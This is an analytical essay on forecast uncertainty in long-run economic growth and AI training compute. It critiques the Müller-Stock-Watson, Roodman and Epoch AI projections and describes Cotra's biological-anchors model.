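Bayesian models make such beliefs explicit. The forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown such as σ, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. Futures simulated from the posterior reflect both future shocks and the remaining uncertainty about the parameters. If the data contain little information about a parameter, its posterior stays close to its prior, so the forecast relies on the prior for that parameter.

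### Income per head over the next century

Müller, Stock and Watson used data from 1900 to 2017 on countries that produce 96% of world output, though no year before 1950 has data for more than 52 countries. Because only slow changes matter for a century-long forecast, they filtered out cycles shorter than about 15 years, which reduces 118 annual figures to 17 numbers for a country with complete data.

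The model splits each country's income into a global factor, which all countries share, and a country-specific gap. Within the sample, the global factor closely follows the OECD average. The gaps close slowly, with a median half-life across countries of 233 years. Sharing information between countries prevents some odd results. When Müller and colleagues forecast each country from its own history alone, South Korea was more than six times as rich as the United States after a hundred years on the median path.

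The global factor has a mean-reverting growth rate, plus ordinary shocks that accumulate. Under the prior for the half-life of a departure from average growth, any value from 50 to 150 years is equally likely. The midpoint of 100 years implies a persistence of about 0.993 a year. The prior for the growth rate's long-run standard deviation ranges from 0.1 to 2 percentage points, with a mean of 1.05.

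Müller and colleagues justify the second prior by noting that average OECD growth was 1.9%, so one standard deviation either way gives 0.9% to 2.9%. That range covers the average growth rates of the OECD and the United States over successive periods of about thirty years. This is a reasonable check, though it uses only four periods. They write that their choice "seems reasonable to us, but others might have different priors".

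The data hardly changed the prior for the standard deviation and left the prior for the half-life essentially unchanged. The posterior median for the standard deviation is 1.13 points, with a 67% interval of 0.73 to 1.52. A constant growth rate of 1.9% would also fit the data, because that value lies inside the 67% band for every year of the sample.

The model's median growth rate for the global factor over the next hundred years is 1.9% a year, with a 67% prediction interval of 0.9% to 2.7%. Compounded over the century, the median gives a 6.5-fold rise and the interval gives a range of about 2.5-fold to 15-fold. The interval for average growth is almost exactly as wide at 50 years as at 100, so uncertainty about the level, on a log scale, doubles between the two dates. It would rise by a factor of 1.4 if the growth rate were known and constant, and by nearly 2.8 if the growth rate followed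 a random walk. A half-life of a century puts the forecast between those cases, and uncertainty about the long-run average (a 67% interval of 0.8% to 2.8%) adds to the spread.

### Why short series cannot choose

If 118 years of data on 113 countries could not precisely determine how much economic growth rates drift, a dozen yearly changes in AI compute are unlikely to do so for compute growth. In the invented series, random-walk slope shocks of 0.1 would raise the expected variance of the twelve observed changes from 0.09 to about 0.11, but chance alone moves an estimate of that variance by about 40% in either direction. A forecaster could therefore easily miss shocks that multiply the standard deviation of a 25-year forecast by nearly five.

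Looking for a pattern in the changes does not help much. A mean-reverting slope makes good years tend to follow good years, but with these parameters the correlation between successive changes is only 0.19, and an estimate from twelve changes has a standard error of 0.29. A correlation of 0.19 would be two standard errors from zero only with about 110 years of data, and even then a test would miss it about half the time.

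Econometricians use unit-root tests for this problem. The usual test checks whether a high value this year tends to precede a fall next year, as it does in a series that returns to a line or a mean. In a random walk, next year's expected value is one times this year's value, plus any drift, and that coefficient of one is the unit root. Econometricians start by assuming that the series is a random walk, then look for evidence against it.

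These tests have little power when reversion is slow compared with the length of the record. A departure that takes decades to fade looks permanent in a sample of a few decades, so the test usually fails to reject a random walk whether or not there is one, and that result is weak evidence either way. When the test is applied to the growth rate of a noisy series, yearly shocks that cancel the following year can also lead it to reject a random walk even when the underlying growth rate follows one.

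The dispute over real economies has lasted for decades. Roodman notes that a line of research beginning with Nelson and Plosser in 1982 favours a unit root in the income per head of leading economies, while other research challenges it. In the best-known challenge, the econometrician Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that a series which always returns to a trend line can pass for a random walk if that line shifts once. An analyst who fits a single line to the whole series finds long runs of values above it and long runs below. The deviations seem never to fade, so the single lasting shift makes a unit-root test indicate that every shock lasts.

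Perron retested the American series that Nelson and Plosser had used, allowing for a single break at the crash of 1929, and rejected the random walk for most of them. For a separate postwar series, he put the break at the oil shock of 1973. Zivot and Andrews objected in 1992 that he had chosen the dates after seeing the data. When they estimated the date as part of the test, the evidence against a random walk weakened for many of the series and strengthened for several others.

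Perron's argument also applies to growth rates. Suppose compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for six years and by 0.8 for the next six. An analyst who assumes constant growth averages the two rates and forecasts 15 orders of magnitude over 25 years. One who sees a temporary departure from a mean of 0.6 forecasts 16. An analyst who sees a lasting break and one who sees a random-walk slope both forecast 20, but their intervals differ in width. The standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude if no more breaks occur and 7.2 if the slope shifts every year. The width therefore depends heavily on how often breaks happen, and a record with one break is a poor basis for estimating that.

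### What the prior does to the interval

Müller and colleagues reran their model with the prior for the growth rate's standard deviation scaled down by half and up by half. The 67% interval for average growth over a century was 0.9–2.7% with the original prior, 1.3–2.6% with the smaller values and 0.5–2.9% with the larger ones. Compounded over the century, these rates give growth of about 4-fold to 14-fold with the smaller values and 1.7-fold to 18-fold with the larger ones. The median growth rate was also lower with the larger values, at 1.75% compared with 1.97% with the smaller ones, because a prior that allows larger swings gives more weight to the recent slowdown.

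The effect on the invented compute series is larger, because slope shocks make up more of its uncertainty. These are the standard deviations at 25 years, in orders of magnitude:

| Slope shock per year | Persistence 0.8 | Persistence 0.95 | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 9.6 | 14.1 |

With twelve data points, a forecaster could defend almost any cell in the table, but being unsure which is right doesn't justify choosing the middle one. Someone who accepts the random walk and gives equal weight to shocks of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 gets an overall standard deviation of 9.4, because the largest value contributes three-quarters of the variance. The result depends most on the upper end of the prior, which is also the part that a short, fairly smooth record does least to check.

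Müller and colleagues ran hindcasts, estimating their model on data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and comparing its forecasts with what followed. All six outcomes for the global factor fell below the median, between the 20th and 41st percentiles. They saw no sign of a faulty model, but the six forecasts overlap and mostly reflect a single slowdown, so they can't show whether the intervals had the right width. The country-specific forecasts are more informative. For the 20-year forecasts made from 1977, 57% of outcomes fell in the bottom quarter of the predicted distribution, where 25% should have. Those made from 1987 and 1997 did better. The test slightly favors the model, since the prior drew on growth figures that a forecaster in 1977 would not have had.

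Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, ran a much broader test. They took 136 series of about 150 years each, covering ten variables such as income growth, inflation and interest rates, and repeatedly forecast each series' average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. Their three simplest models treat the variable as a constant plus noise, a mean-reverting process and a random walk, respectively. When the variable is a growth rate, these models closely match the three assumptions above. The other models, from Müller and Watson's *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (2016), use only slow movements in the data.

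The mean-reverting model did reasonably well for variables that seem to have a stable mean, including income growth. In half of the samples, its 68% intervals covered between 61% and 80% of outcomes at 10 years and between 53% and 78% at 25 years. Lunsford and West did not include the constant-plus-noise model among those they judged well calibrated. The random walk did best for interest rates and other variables with no stable mean. No model was well calibrated at 50 years for either group.

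This is the best available evidence for a mean-reverting growth rate, and it supports that assumption for horizons up to about 25 years. It comes from national economies, and every forecast used at least 48 years of data. No record of AI compute is that long, and there is little reason to assume that compute growth has as stable a mean as national income growth.

### Growth that depends on the size of the economy

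All three assumptions make growth independent of how large the series has become. Roodman's model drops that. He estimated gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019, mostly by multiplying estimates of population by estimates of income per head. On those figures output rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars, and its growth rate rose along with it. With *Y* for output, his equation can be written as

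growth rate = *sY*ᴮ + δ + noise

The first term is the return from reinvesting output in people, capital and ideas, and δ is a slow decay. If *B* were zero, the model would be a random walk with drift. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. Because each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and this superexponential curve reaches infinity at a definite date.

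Roodman's model treats shocks as continuous random changes in output that affect later growth. A plague that reduces output also slows later growth, while an early invention speeds it up. In simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE, one economy takes off by 3000 BCE and others have still not taken off by 5000 CE. The noise in the growth rate also increases with output, in proportion to the square root of *Y*ᴮ. Roodman chose that form because it makes the equation solvable, and he acknowledges that it may misstate how random economic history has been.

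Starting from output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, and the chance that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plain-language account of the work, gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047. This is a confidence interval for the median, not a prediction interval for the date of the explosion, and it doesn't account for the choice of data. Adding rough estimates back to a million years ago moves the median to 2041. Adding those estimates and also using yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 moves it to 2060.

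Roodman also tested the model against history, fitting it only to the data before each date and then checking where the next observation fell among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the 14 resulting percentiles would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and independent of one another. The observation for 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and those for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four since 1990 were all low. Growth was faster during the industrial revolution than the model predicted from earlier data, and recent growth has been slower than it predicted.

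On a smooth path with *B* at 0.55, an explosion in 2047 requires the economy to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but growth had averaged about 3.7% since 2000. This gap is a serious reason to doubt the model's date.

This kind of failure has happened before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population data. The curve matched the data very well, and they predicted, apparently tongue in cheek, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

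Roodman treats his model's projection of infinite output as a sign that something the model leaves out will start to matter. He tested one candidate, a stock of natural resources that production uses up, in a related model with several inputs. Accelerating growth exhausted the resources, and output fell to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that either a great acceleration or a collapse is possible.

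Roodman's bands for future output include shocks and parameter error but, as he notes, not uncertainty about the structure of the model. The same is true of the forecast by Müller and colleagues, whose 67% interval for growth in average world income over the next century is 1.1% to 3.0% a year. Their model has no mechanism for growth to keep accelerating, while Roodman's has almost no way for it to stay steady. Averaging the two forecasts would require a probability for each model. The most direct evidence for those probabilities comes from the few decades since 1960, when growth did not accelerate as Roodman's equation implies it should have.

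## Epoch's seventy-year projection of training compute

Epoch AI's 2022 projection of AI training compute lets the growth rate change once, at an uncertain date, from the fast growth of the deep-learning boom to slower growth in line with Moore's law, whereas Müller, Stock and Watson let the growth rate change a little every year. The projection uses seventy years of data, from 1952 to 2022, and runs to 2080. Epoch AI meant it to replace the compute forecast in Cotra's biological anchors, a model of when transformative AI might arrive. Epoch AI called its forecasts "projections, not predictions" because they extend past trends naively. They still have 95% intervals, and the first date in the table has now passed.

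### The trend that could not last

The argument that fast growth must end began with an estimate of a much steeper trend. OpenAI's 2018 *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that training compute rose 300,000-fold between the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012 and the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI gave no interval for future growth. It thought nobody should be confident that the trend would stop soon, noting that the largest runs used hardware costing only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It also warned that one can't tell from past trends how long a trend will last.

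Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when the money would run out. Compute was rising tenfold about every year, but its price was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. By his calculation, the cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. If the US government spent 1% of GDP on one experiment, roughly the peak share it gave the Manhattan Project, it could afford $200 billion. That is 4.3 orders of magnitude more, or five to six years of growth. A technology company with $20 billion to spend would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most. (His footnotes invert one of the growth rates. Corrected, the government's limit arrives after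 4.5 to 5.5 years, which hardly affects the argument.)

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, used Google's cloud prices to estimate the cost of continuing the same trend. The largest training run would cost more than a year's spending on the Apollo programme by October 2024 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still exceed GDP by May 2027. They doubted that chipmakers could supply enough processors or that engineers could coordinate so many. They expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it had not broken already. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, compared with 20,000 on the trend line.

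They were right about the break. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero onwards, the largest run of mid-2025 would have used more than 10³¹ FLOP. The largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost roughly $490 million. The extrapolation is 4.7 orders of magnitude too high after less than eight years. Even the interval from Farmer and Lafond's formula, given five yearly changes and the invented series' shocks of 0.3, would have extended only 3.7 orders of magnitude either way.

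### Three eras and several growth rates

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled the dataset behind the projection. It covers 123 milestone systems, which they chose mainly for citations, historical importance or state-of-the-art results. They fitted a separate trend to each of three groups:

| Group | Systems | Orders of magnitude a year | Doubling time | 95% interval for doubling time |
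|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, 1952–2010 | 19 | 0.2 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Regular-scale systems, 2010–2022 | 72 | 0.6 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale systems, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 0.4 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap of 1,000 random resamples, the method Epoch AI also used to estimate when training runs would reach a year in length. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two, because two ways of estimating the same system's compute tended to differ by about that much.

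For almost the same period as OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2, so the new estimate of about six months does not mean that OpenAI made an arithmetical mistake. Their preferred explanation for the shorter doubling time is that large companies began a separate line of very expensive models in late 2015, starting about two orders of magnitude above the rest. Fitting a single line through both groups makes that jump in level look like faster growth. They also cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier, and put the doubling time at more than two years. Analysts studying overlapping parts of one decade therefore estimated doubling times of 3.4 months, about six months and more than two years, and none of the bootstrap intervals in the table includes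 all three.

Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. They said they were not confident in this division into groups, although other thresholds barely changed the slopes.

The bootstrap also assumes a fixed trend line, so it understates the error in the slope if shocks accumulate. For large-scale systems, the 95% interval was 0.2 to 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Compute for frontier language models has grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year since 2020. The two groups of systems differ, but a forecaster who had used that interval in 2022 to predict growth at the frontier would have predicted growth that was much too slow.

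### How the projection works

Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths for the compute used in the largest training run. For each path, it estimated a fast growth rate from a random resample of the systems since 2010 and a slow one from a resample of the earlier systems. It then drew a reversion date, when growth is supposed to be halfway between the two rates.

The reversion dates come from Carey's budget argument, repeated with a six-month doubling time. In the bearish scenario, the cost of compute takes 12 years to fall tenfold, and fast growth lasts about 8 years. In the middle scenario, the cost falls tenfold in 7 years, specialised hardware adds about 3 years, and fast growth lasts 12 years. In the bullish scenario, the cost falls tenfold in 4 years, specialised hardware adds 6 years, and fast growth lasts 18 years. Epoch AI put a distribution around each date and weighted the scenarios 0.75,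 0.20 and 0.05, which it described as best guesses. The weighted average of the three central dates is 2031.

The three scenarios assume different rates of decline in hardware prices, but nearly the same limit on spending for a training run. With a six-month doubling, compute grows by 0.60 orders of magnitude a year. In the bearish scenario, the price of compute falls by 0.08 orders of magnitude a year, so spending grows by 0.52 a year, or 4.2 over eight years. The same calculation gives 4.1 for the middle scenario and 4.2 for the bullish one, leaving out the years that specialised hardware adds. All three therefore end when spending has risen about 15,000-fold, for example from $10 million to $150 billion. The bearish date still looks reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model cost $490 million and that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, they reach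 $150 billion around 2030.

For the slow growth rate, Epoch AI narrowed the interval by hand. It considered the error bars from 19 early systems too wide for something as well established as Moore's law, so it averaged each estimate with the growth rate of an exact 20-month doubling:

slow rate = √(estimated rate × rate for a 20-month doubling)

The second factor is constant, so this halves the error on a log scale. A range of 17 to 29 months for the doubling time narrows to about 18 to 24.

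This is hard to justify. Moore's law has described chips well up to now, but the growth of training compute after the boom will also depend on budgets. Epoch AI itself thought that Moore's law might break down within a few decades, and that compute might then double much more slowly than every 20 months. Suppose budgets grow 3% a year with the economy and compute gets ten times cheaper every 12 years, as in the bearish scenario. Compute then grows by only 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, which is far outside the narrowed range, and after thirty years it is 2.5 orders of magnitude lower than if it had grown by 0.18 a year.

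The two rates are blended by a weight *w*, which starts at one and falls towards zero:

growth rate in year *t* = (fast rate)ʷ × (slow rate)¹⁻ʷ

*w* = exp[−(*t* − 2022)² / 2(*T* − 2022)²]

where *T* is the reversion date. Epoch AI states that the weight is exactly one half at the reversion date. Setting *t* equal to *T*, however, gives exp(−½), which is 0.61. The weight falls to one half about 18% later, in mid-2031 for a reversion date of 2030 and in 2043 for a date of 2040. Growth in the reversion year is then 0.37 orders of magnitude instead of 0.33. The slip eventually adds about 0.5 orders of magnitude to a path that reverts in 2030 and 1.2 to one that reverts in 2040.

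### Why the interval stops widening so fast

The first four columns below give the projection in powers of ten, so 26 means 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column adds shocks of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2022, which are not in the original projection.

| Year | Median | 95% interval | Width | Width with accumulating shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 25.90 | 25.33 to 26.14 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 2030 | 28.67 | 26.71 to 29.47 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
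| 2040 | 32.42 | 29.27 to 34.71 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 2050 | 35.26 | 31.78 to 38.86 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 2060 | 38.10 | 34.35 to 42.49 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
| 2070 | 40.79 | 36.83 to 45.49 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| 2080 | 43.32 | 39.04 to 48.18 | 9.1 | 12.8 |

The original interval widens by 2 orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2030, but by only 0.5 between 2070 and 2080. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about the reversion date, when growth slows. The gap between a path that is still growing fast and one that has already slowed can widen by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Once both have slowed, the gap stays about the same. Under the printed formula, each year's delay in the reversion date eventually raises compute by 0.44 orders of magnitude, so paths that revert in 2030 and 2040 end up 4.4 orders of magnitude apart.

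After that, the interval widens only because the slow growth rates differ, and taking the geometric average halved those differences. Without the averaging, the 2080 interval would be roughly 9.9 orders of magnitude wide instead of 9.1. A growth rate that followed a random walk would also widen the interval. Epoch AI in effect assumed that growth returns to a mean it already knew quite precisely.

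The interval is also lopsided in the early years. In 2025 the upper limit is 0.24 above the median and the lower limit is 0.57 below it. In this model, fast growth can end early but can't exceed the historical trend.

The median grows faster in the 2070s than the formulas imply. It rises by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, which is a doubling every 14 months. Under the formulas, even a path with a reversion date of 2040 should have a weight of only 0.01 on the fast rate by 2075 and double about every 20 months. The code that produced the table probably differs from the published description, so the long-range medians may be too high for the stated assumptions.

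### What happened in 2025 and 2026

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 26.70 on the table's scale, which is 3.6 times the interval's upper limit of 1.4 × 10²⁶ for 2025. If the table's 2025 means 1 January, the limit had risen to about 3 × 10²⁶ by July, which is still below Grok 4's compute.

Measurement error probably doesn't explain the miss. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of the previous model, Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on its training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI. It classed the estimate as high-precision. Even if the true figure were a third of that, it would still be slightly above the limit.

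The miss depends on one company, xAI. Without it, the largest 2025 estimate on Epoch AI's list is 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, a speculative figure almost exactly at the upper limit. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵, slightly below the median. The largest run is an extreme value, so a single developer willing to spend more than the others can raise it a lot.

If Epoch AI had used the ten-month doubling time of the large-scale systems instead of six months, its 2025 median would have been about 25.2 instead of 25.9, a larger miss. The faster trend was therefore the better choice, though in 2022 the slower one was arguably the more natural guide to the largest models.

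No 2026 estimate is available yet to score the projection against. Interpolating between the table's rows gives an interval for that year of about 25.6 to 26.8 in log10 FLOP, with a median of 26.45. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. At 26.70 it would fall inside the interval, but a run 30% larger would fall outside. If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about four times the upper limit.

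There is reason to expect less than that. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, predicted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that until 2027 no new run would use 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Developers now publish few training details, so the true figure for 2026 may never be known.

The projection's lower limit for 2030 is 26.71, and Grok 4 had already raised the record to 26.70 in 2025. Since a record can't fall, almost all of the probability that the projection gave to values below that limit was misplaced.

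### Whether to add a random walk

Each simulated path is smooth. The paths differ in their growth rates and reversion dates, but none has a good or bad year. The interval therefore covers uncertainty about the parameters and omits future shocks. Adding independent shocks of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year gives them a combined standard deviation of 0.3 × √28, or 1.6, by 2050. That is a 95% width of 6.2. Treating the two sources of error as independent and roughly normal, the combined width is

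√(7.1² + 6.2²) = 9.4

The proportional effect is much larger in the early years, with the 2025 interval almost three times as wide.

The best reason to add such a term is that investment shocks persist. AI chip sales surged after the release of ChatGPT. Growth slowed after 2023, but sales did not fall back to where they would have been without the surge. Companies kept the chips and added to them with later purchases. The effects of a missed investment can last just as long. Epoch AI estimates that building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years, so a decision not to start one reduces supply for years afterwards.

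The 2025 outcome also supports including the term for yearly shocks. Shocks of about 0.22 a year would have widened the interval enough to include Grok 4. One outcome is weak evidence, but early misses are to be expected when an interval leaves out yearly shocks.

However, much of the apparent volatility in compute data is temporary. If each estimate has an independent error of up to a factor of two, as Sevilla and colleagues assumed, the errors alone produce yearly changes with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a series whose measured changes have a standard deviation of 0.3, that leaves only 0.17 for real shocks. Shocks of that size would widen the 2050 interval to 7.9, not 9.4. Some more recent estimates have larger errors. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and in tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2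 on average.

Pauses and jumps in the record also tend to offset each other. On Epoch AI's estimates, no model released in 2024 exceeded the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023. The record then rose tenfold in 2025. These two yearly changes, zero and one order of magnitude, have a standard deviation of 0.7, but their average of 0.5 is close to the long-run trend. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero was so far above the trend in 2017 that the record hardly moved for three years, whereas a random walk starting from AlphaGo Zero would have kept its whole lead over the trend.

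It is not always clear whether a shock will last. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and Transformer gives two explanations. OpenAI lacked the chips for a much larger run, but new data centres would end that shortage. Researchers had also found that they could improve models more cheaply by training them to reason after pretraining. If such methods keep their advantage, the reduction in pretraining compute could last.

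Budgets and physical limits are a stronger objection at long horizons. Training Grok 4 cost about a dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI finds since 2023, a dollar will buy about 2 × 10²² FLOP in 2050. The median projection for that year would cost $10 trillion for one training run. The upper limit would cost about $40 quadrillion, several hundred times current world output. Even if the price of compute fell tenfold every four years, the upper limit would cost several times current world output. Accumulating shocks would raise that limit further, mostly by adding paths that nobody could pay for unless AI transformed the economy first.

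Limits also affect growth before it reaches them. Training compute is growing fivefold a year and new chip capacity 2.5-fold, so the share of new capacity that a frontier run needs doubles every year. A year of unusually fast growth leaves less room for further growth and makes slower growth afterwards more likely, a feedback that projections with independent shocks leave out.

Finally, the largest run to date can't shrink, but a random walk with slow growth of 0.18 orders of magnitude a year and shocks of 0.3 falls in more than a quarter of years. A forecaster can avoid this by simulating the largest run of each year, which can fall, and taking the highest so far. That removes many of the low outcomes in the early years.

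On balance, the 2022 interval should have included accumulating shocks for the first decade, when limits were still distant and the smooth paths were implausibly close together. The case is weaker for 2050, because genuine shocks of 0.17 a year add less than one order of magnitude to the interval's width, while moving the reversion date by five years moves the forecast by about two. Better evidence on budgets and on growth after the boom would improve the long-range interval more than treating yearly noise more carefully.

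### Scenarios in place of one interval

Epoch AI later took a different approach in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which forecasts the number of notable models above levels such as 10²⁶ FLOP, because laws including the EU AI Act use compute thresholds to decide which models to regulate. Three of the forecast's six inputs differ between a conservative, a median and an aggressive scenario: investment in the largest run, the total number of models, and the number close to the frontier. The other three, hardware price-performance, the length of training runs and the distribution of compute across models, vary at random within each scenario to give it an 80% interval.

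The hardware for the largest training run in 2030 costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario, $200 billion in the median and $1 trillion in the aggressive one. The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP in the three scenarios is 61, 235 and 528. The conservative scenario assumes that companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing investment. The aggressive one assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon. Epoch AI based the scenarios on past trends and announced construction plans, and checked them against forecasts from 13 of its staff.

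Epoch AI also checked how much electricity its projection would require. The first versions put investment at about $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. Both implied an unreasonable demand for power, so Epoch AI reduced them. With the reduced figures, training in 2030 needs about 50 gigawatts in the median scenario and 700 in the aggressive one. Epoch AI expected total AI capacity of around 100 gigawatts by then, and the highest outside forecast it found was also about 700. Epoch AI made this adjustment by hand too, but it is easier to defend than the narrowing of Moore's law because it uses evidence about a specific limit on growth.

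The 80% intervals are easy to misread because each is conditional on its scenario, and the scenarios have no probabilities. The conservative and aggressive cases are "plausible extremes", so a reader can't tell whether the outcome should fall between them 80% of the time or 99%, and can't score the overall range for coverage. The range also excludes an investment crash. Even the conservative case has a plateau and no downturn, on the grounds that 15 years of growth and existing construction plans are strong evidence against a decline. That may be right for the next year or two, but a long trend is weak evidence against a break, as OpenAI's trend was.

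Epoch AI ran hindcasts of the number of new models in 2024. They were off by an average of 5 models per threshold when made from data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when made from data up to 2019. These hindcasts extrapolated the average compute trend directly, without rebuilding it from investment and hardware, so they provide little evidence about the scenarios, and they did not test the coverage of the 80% intervals.

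The approach does make the main disagreement visible. Someone who thinks a $1 trillion cluster is absurd can discard the aggressive scenario and keep the rest, whereas the 2022 interval combines views about budgets, hardware and Moore's law into one pair of numbers. The newer median is also much higher, and is based on training compute continuing to grow 4.6-fold a year. Growth at that rate from Grok-3 in February 2025 would reach almost 10³⁰ FLOP by early 2030, about three times the upper limit of the 2022 projection.

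Epoch AI has since argued that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a modest number of chips almost at once. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning and deployment. Investors are unlikely to commit to a thousandfold increase in one step, so they fund a smaller one and wait to see what it earns before deciding on the next. Longer projects delay each of those decisions.

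OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made the estimate, and its stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. If lead times lengthen by a year with each tenfold increase in scale, the date moves to about 2035. That is a delay of about five years rather than two, because delays accumulate from one round of investment to the next. The size of the effect is uncertain. Elsewhere the same article gives an increase in lead time of eight months per tenfold step, with four months considered plausible, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

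This mechanism also affects the random walk, because a company that gets ahead waits longer for its next expansion and loses part of its lead. Growth slows as the stock of compute gets larger, whereas in Roodman's model of the world economy growth speeds up with size. Differences between paths therefore tend to shrink instead of compounding.

The slowdown has not yet appeared in spending by the leading developers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its recent findings, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Both rates exceed the lead-time estimate of 2.2-fold growth. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These figures partly reflect projects that companies began one or two years earlier, so they only weakly test an argument about delays. Epoch AI also expected growth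 in training runs to slow later than growth in the total stock of compute, since developers could keep increasing training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of their chips.

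## Cotra's biological anchors and the models that followed

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, for which Epoch AI made its 2022 projection, combines a compute forecast with an estimate of how much compute transformative AI would require. Nobody knows that requirement to within a few orders of magnitude, so timeline models treat it as a probability distribution. The chance that transformative AI is achievable by a given year is the chance that the compute available by then meets the requirement.

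If we knew how much compute would be available each year, all the uncertainty about the date would come from not knowing how much is required. The slower compute grew, the more years the same uncertainty about the requirement would span.

### Six guesses at the requirement

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. She defined transformative AI on the podcast AXRP (2021) as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster.

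She used six analogies with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest is all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. A third takes the size of the human genome as a guide to the number of parameters. The other three, which carried the most weight, assume a neural network that uses about ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience. For these,

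training compute = FLOP per second × horizon length × number of data points

The horizon length is how long the model must run, in seconds of its own experience, to produce one useful data point. Predicting the next word takes about a second, but learning to run a research project might take years. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A year has about 30 million seconds, so lengthening the horizon from one second to one year adds more than 7 orders of magnitude to the training compute required. Her median estimate of that compute was about 10³¹ FLOP with short horizons and 10³⁸ with long ones.

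According to a summary by Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The combined distribution gave appreciable probability to requirements from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out the three trends that determined the compute available. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Together these trends give the growth of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms. If algorithms halve the compute required every three years, effective compute grows by 0.34 orders of magnitude a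 year at first and by 0.23 once spending grows only as fast as the economy. The 7 orders of magnitude between short and long horizons take 21 years to cross at the first rate and 30 at the second.

The distribution therefore extends much further on the late side than on the early side. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* gives its cumulative probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra put her own median at 2050.

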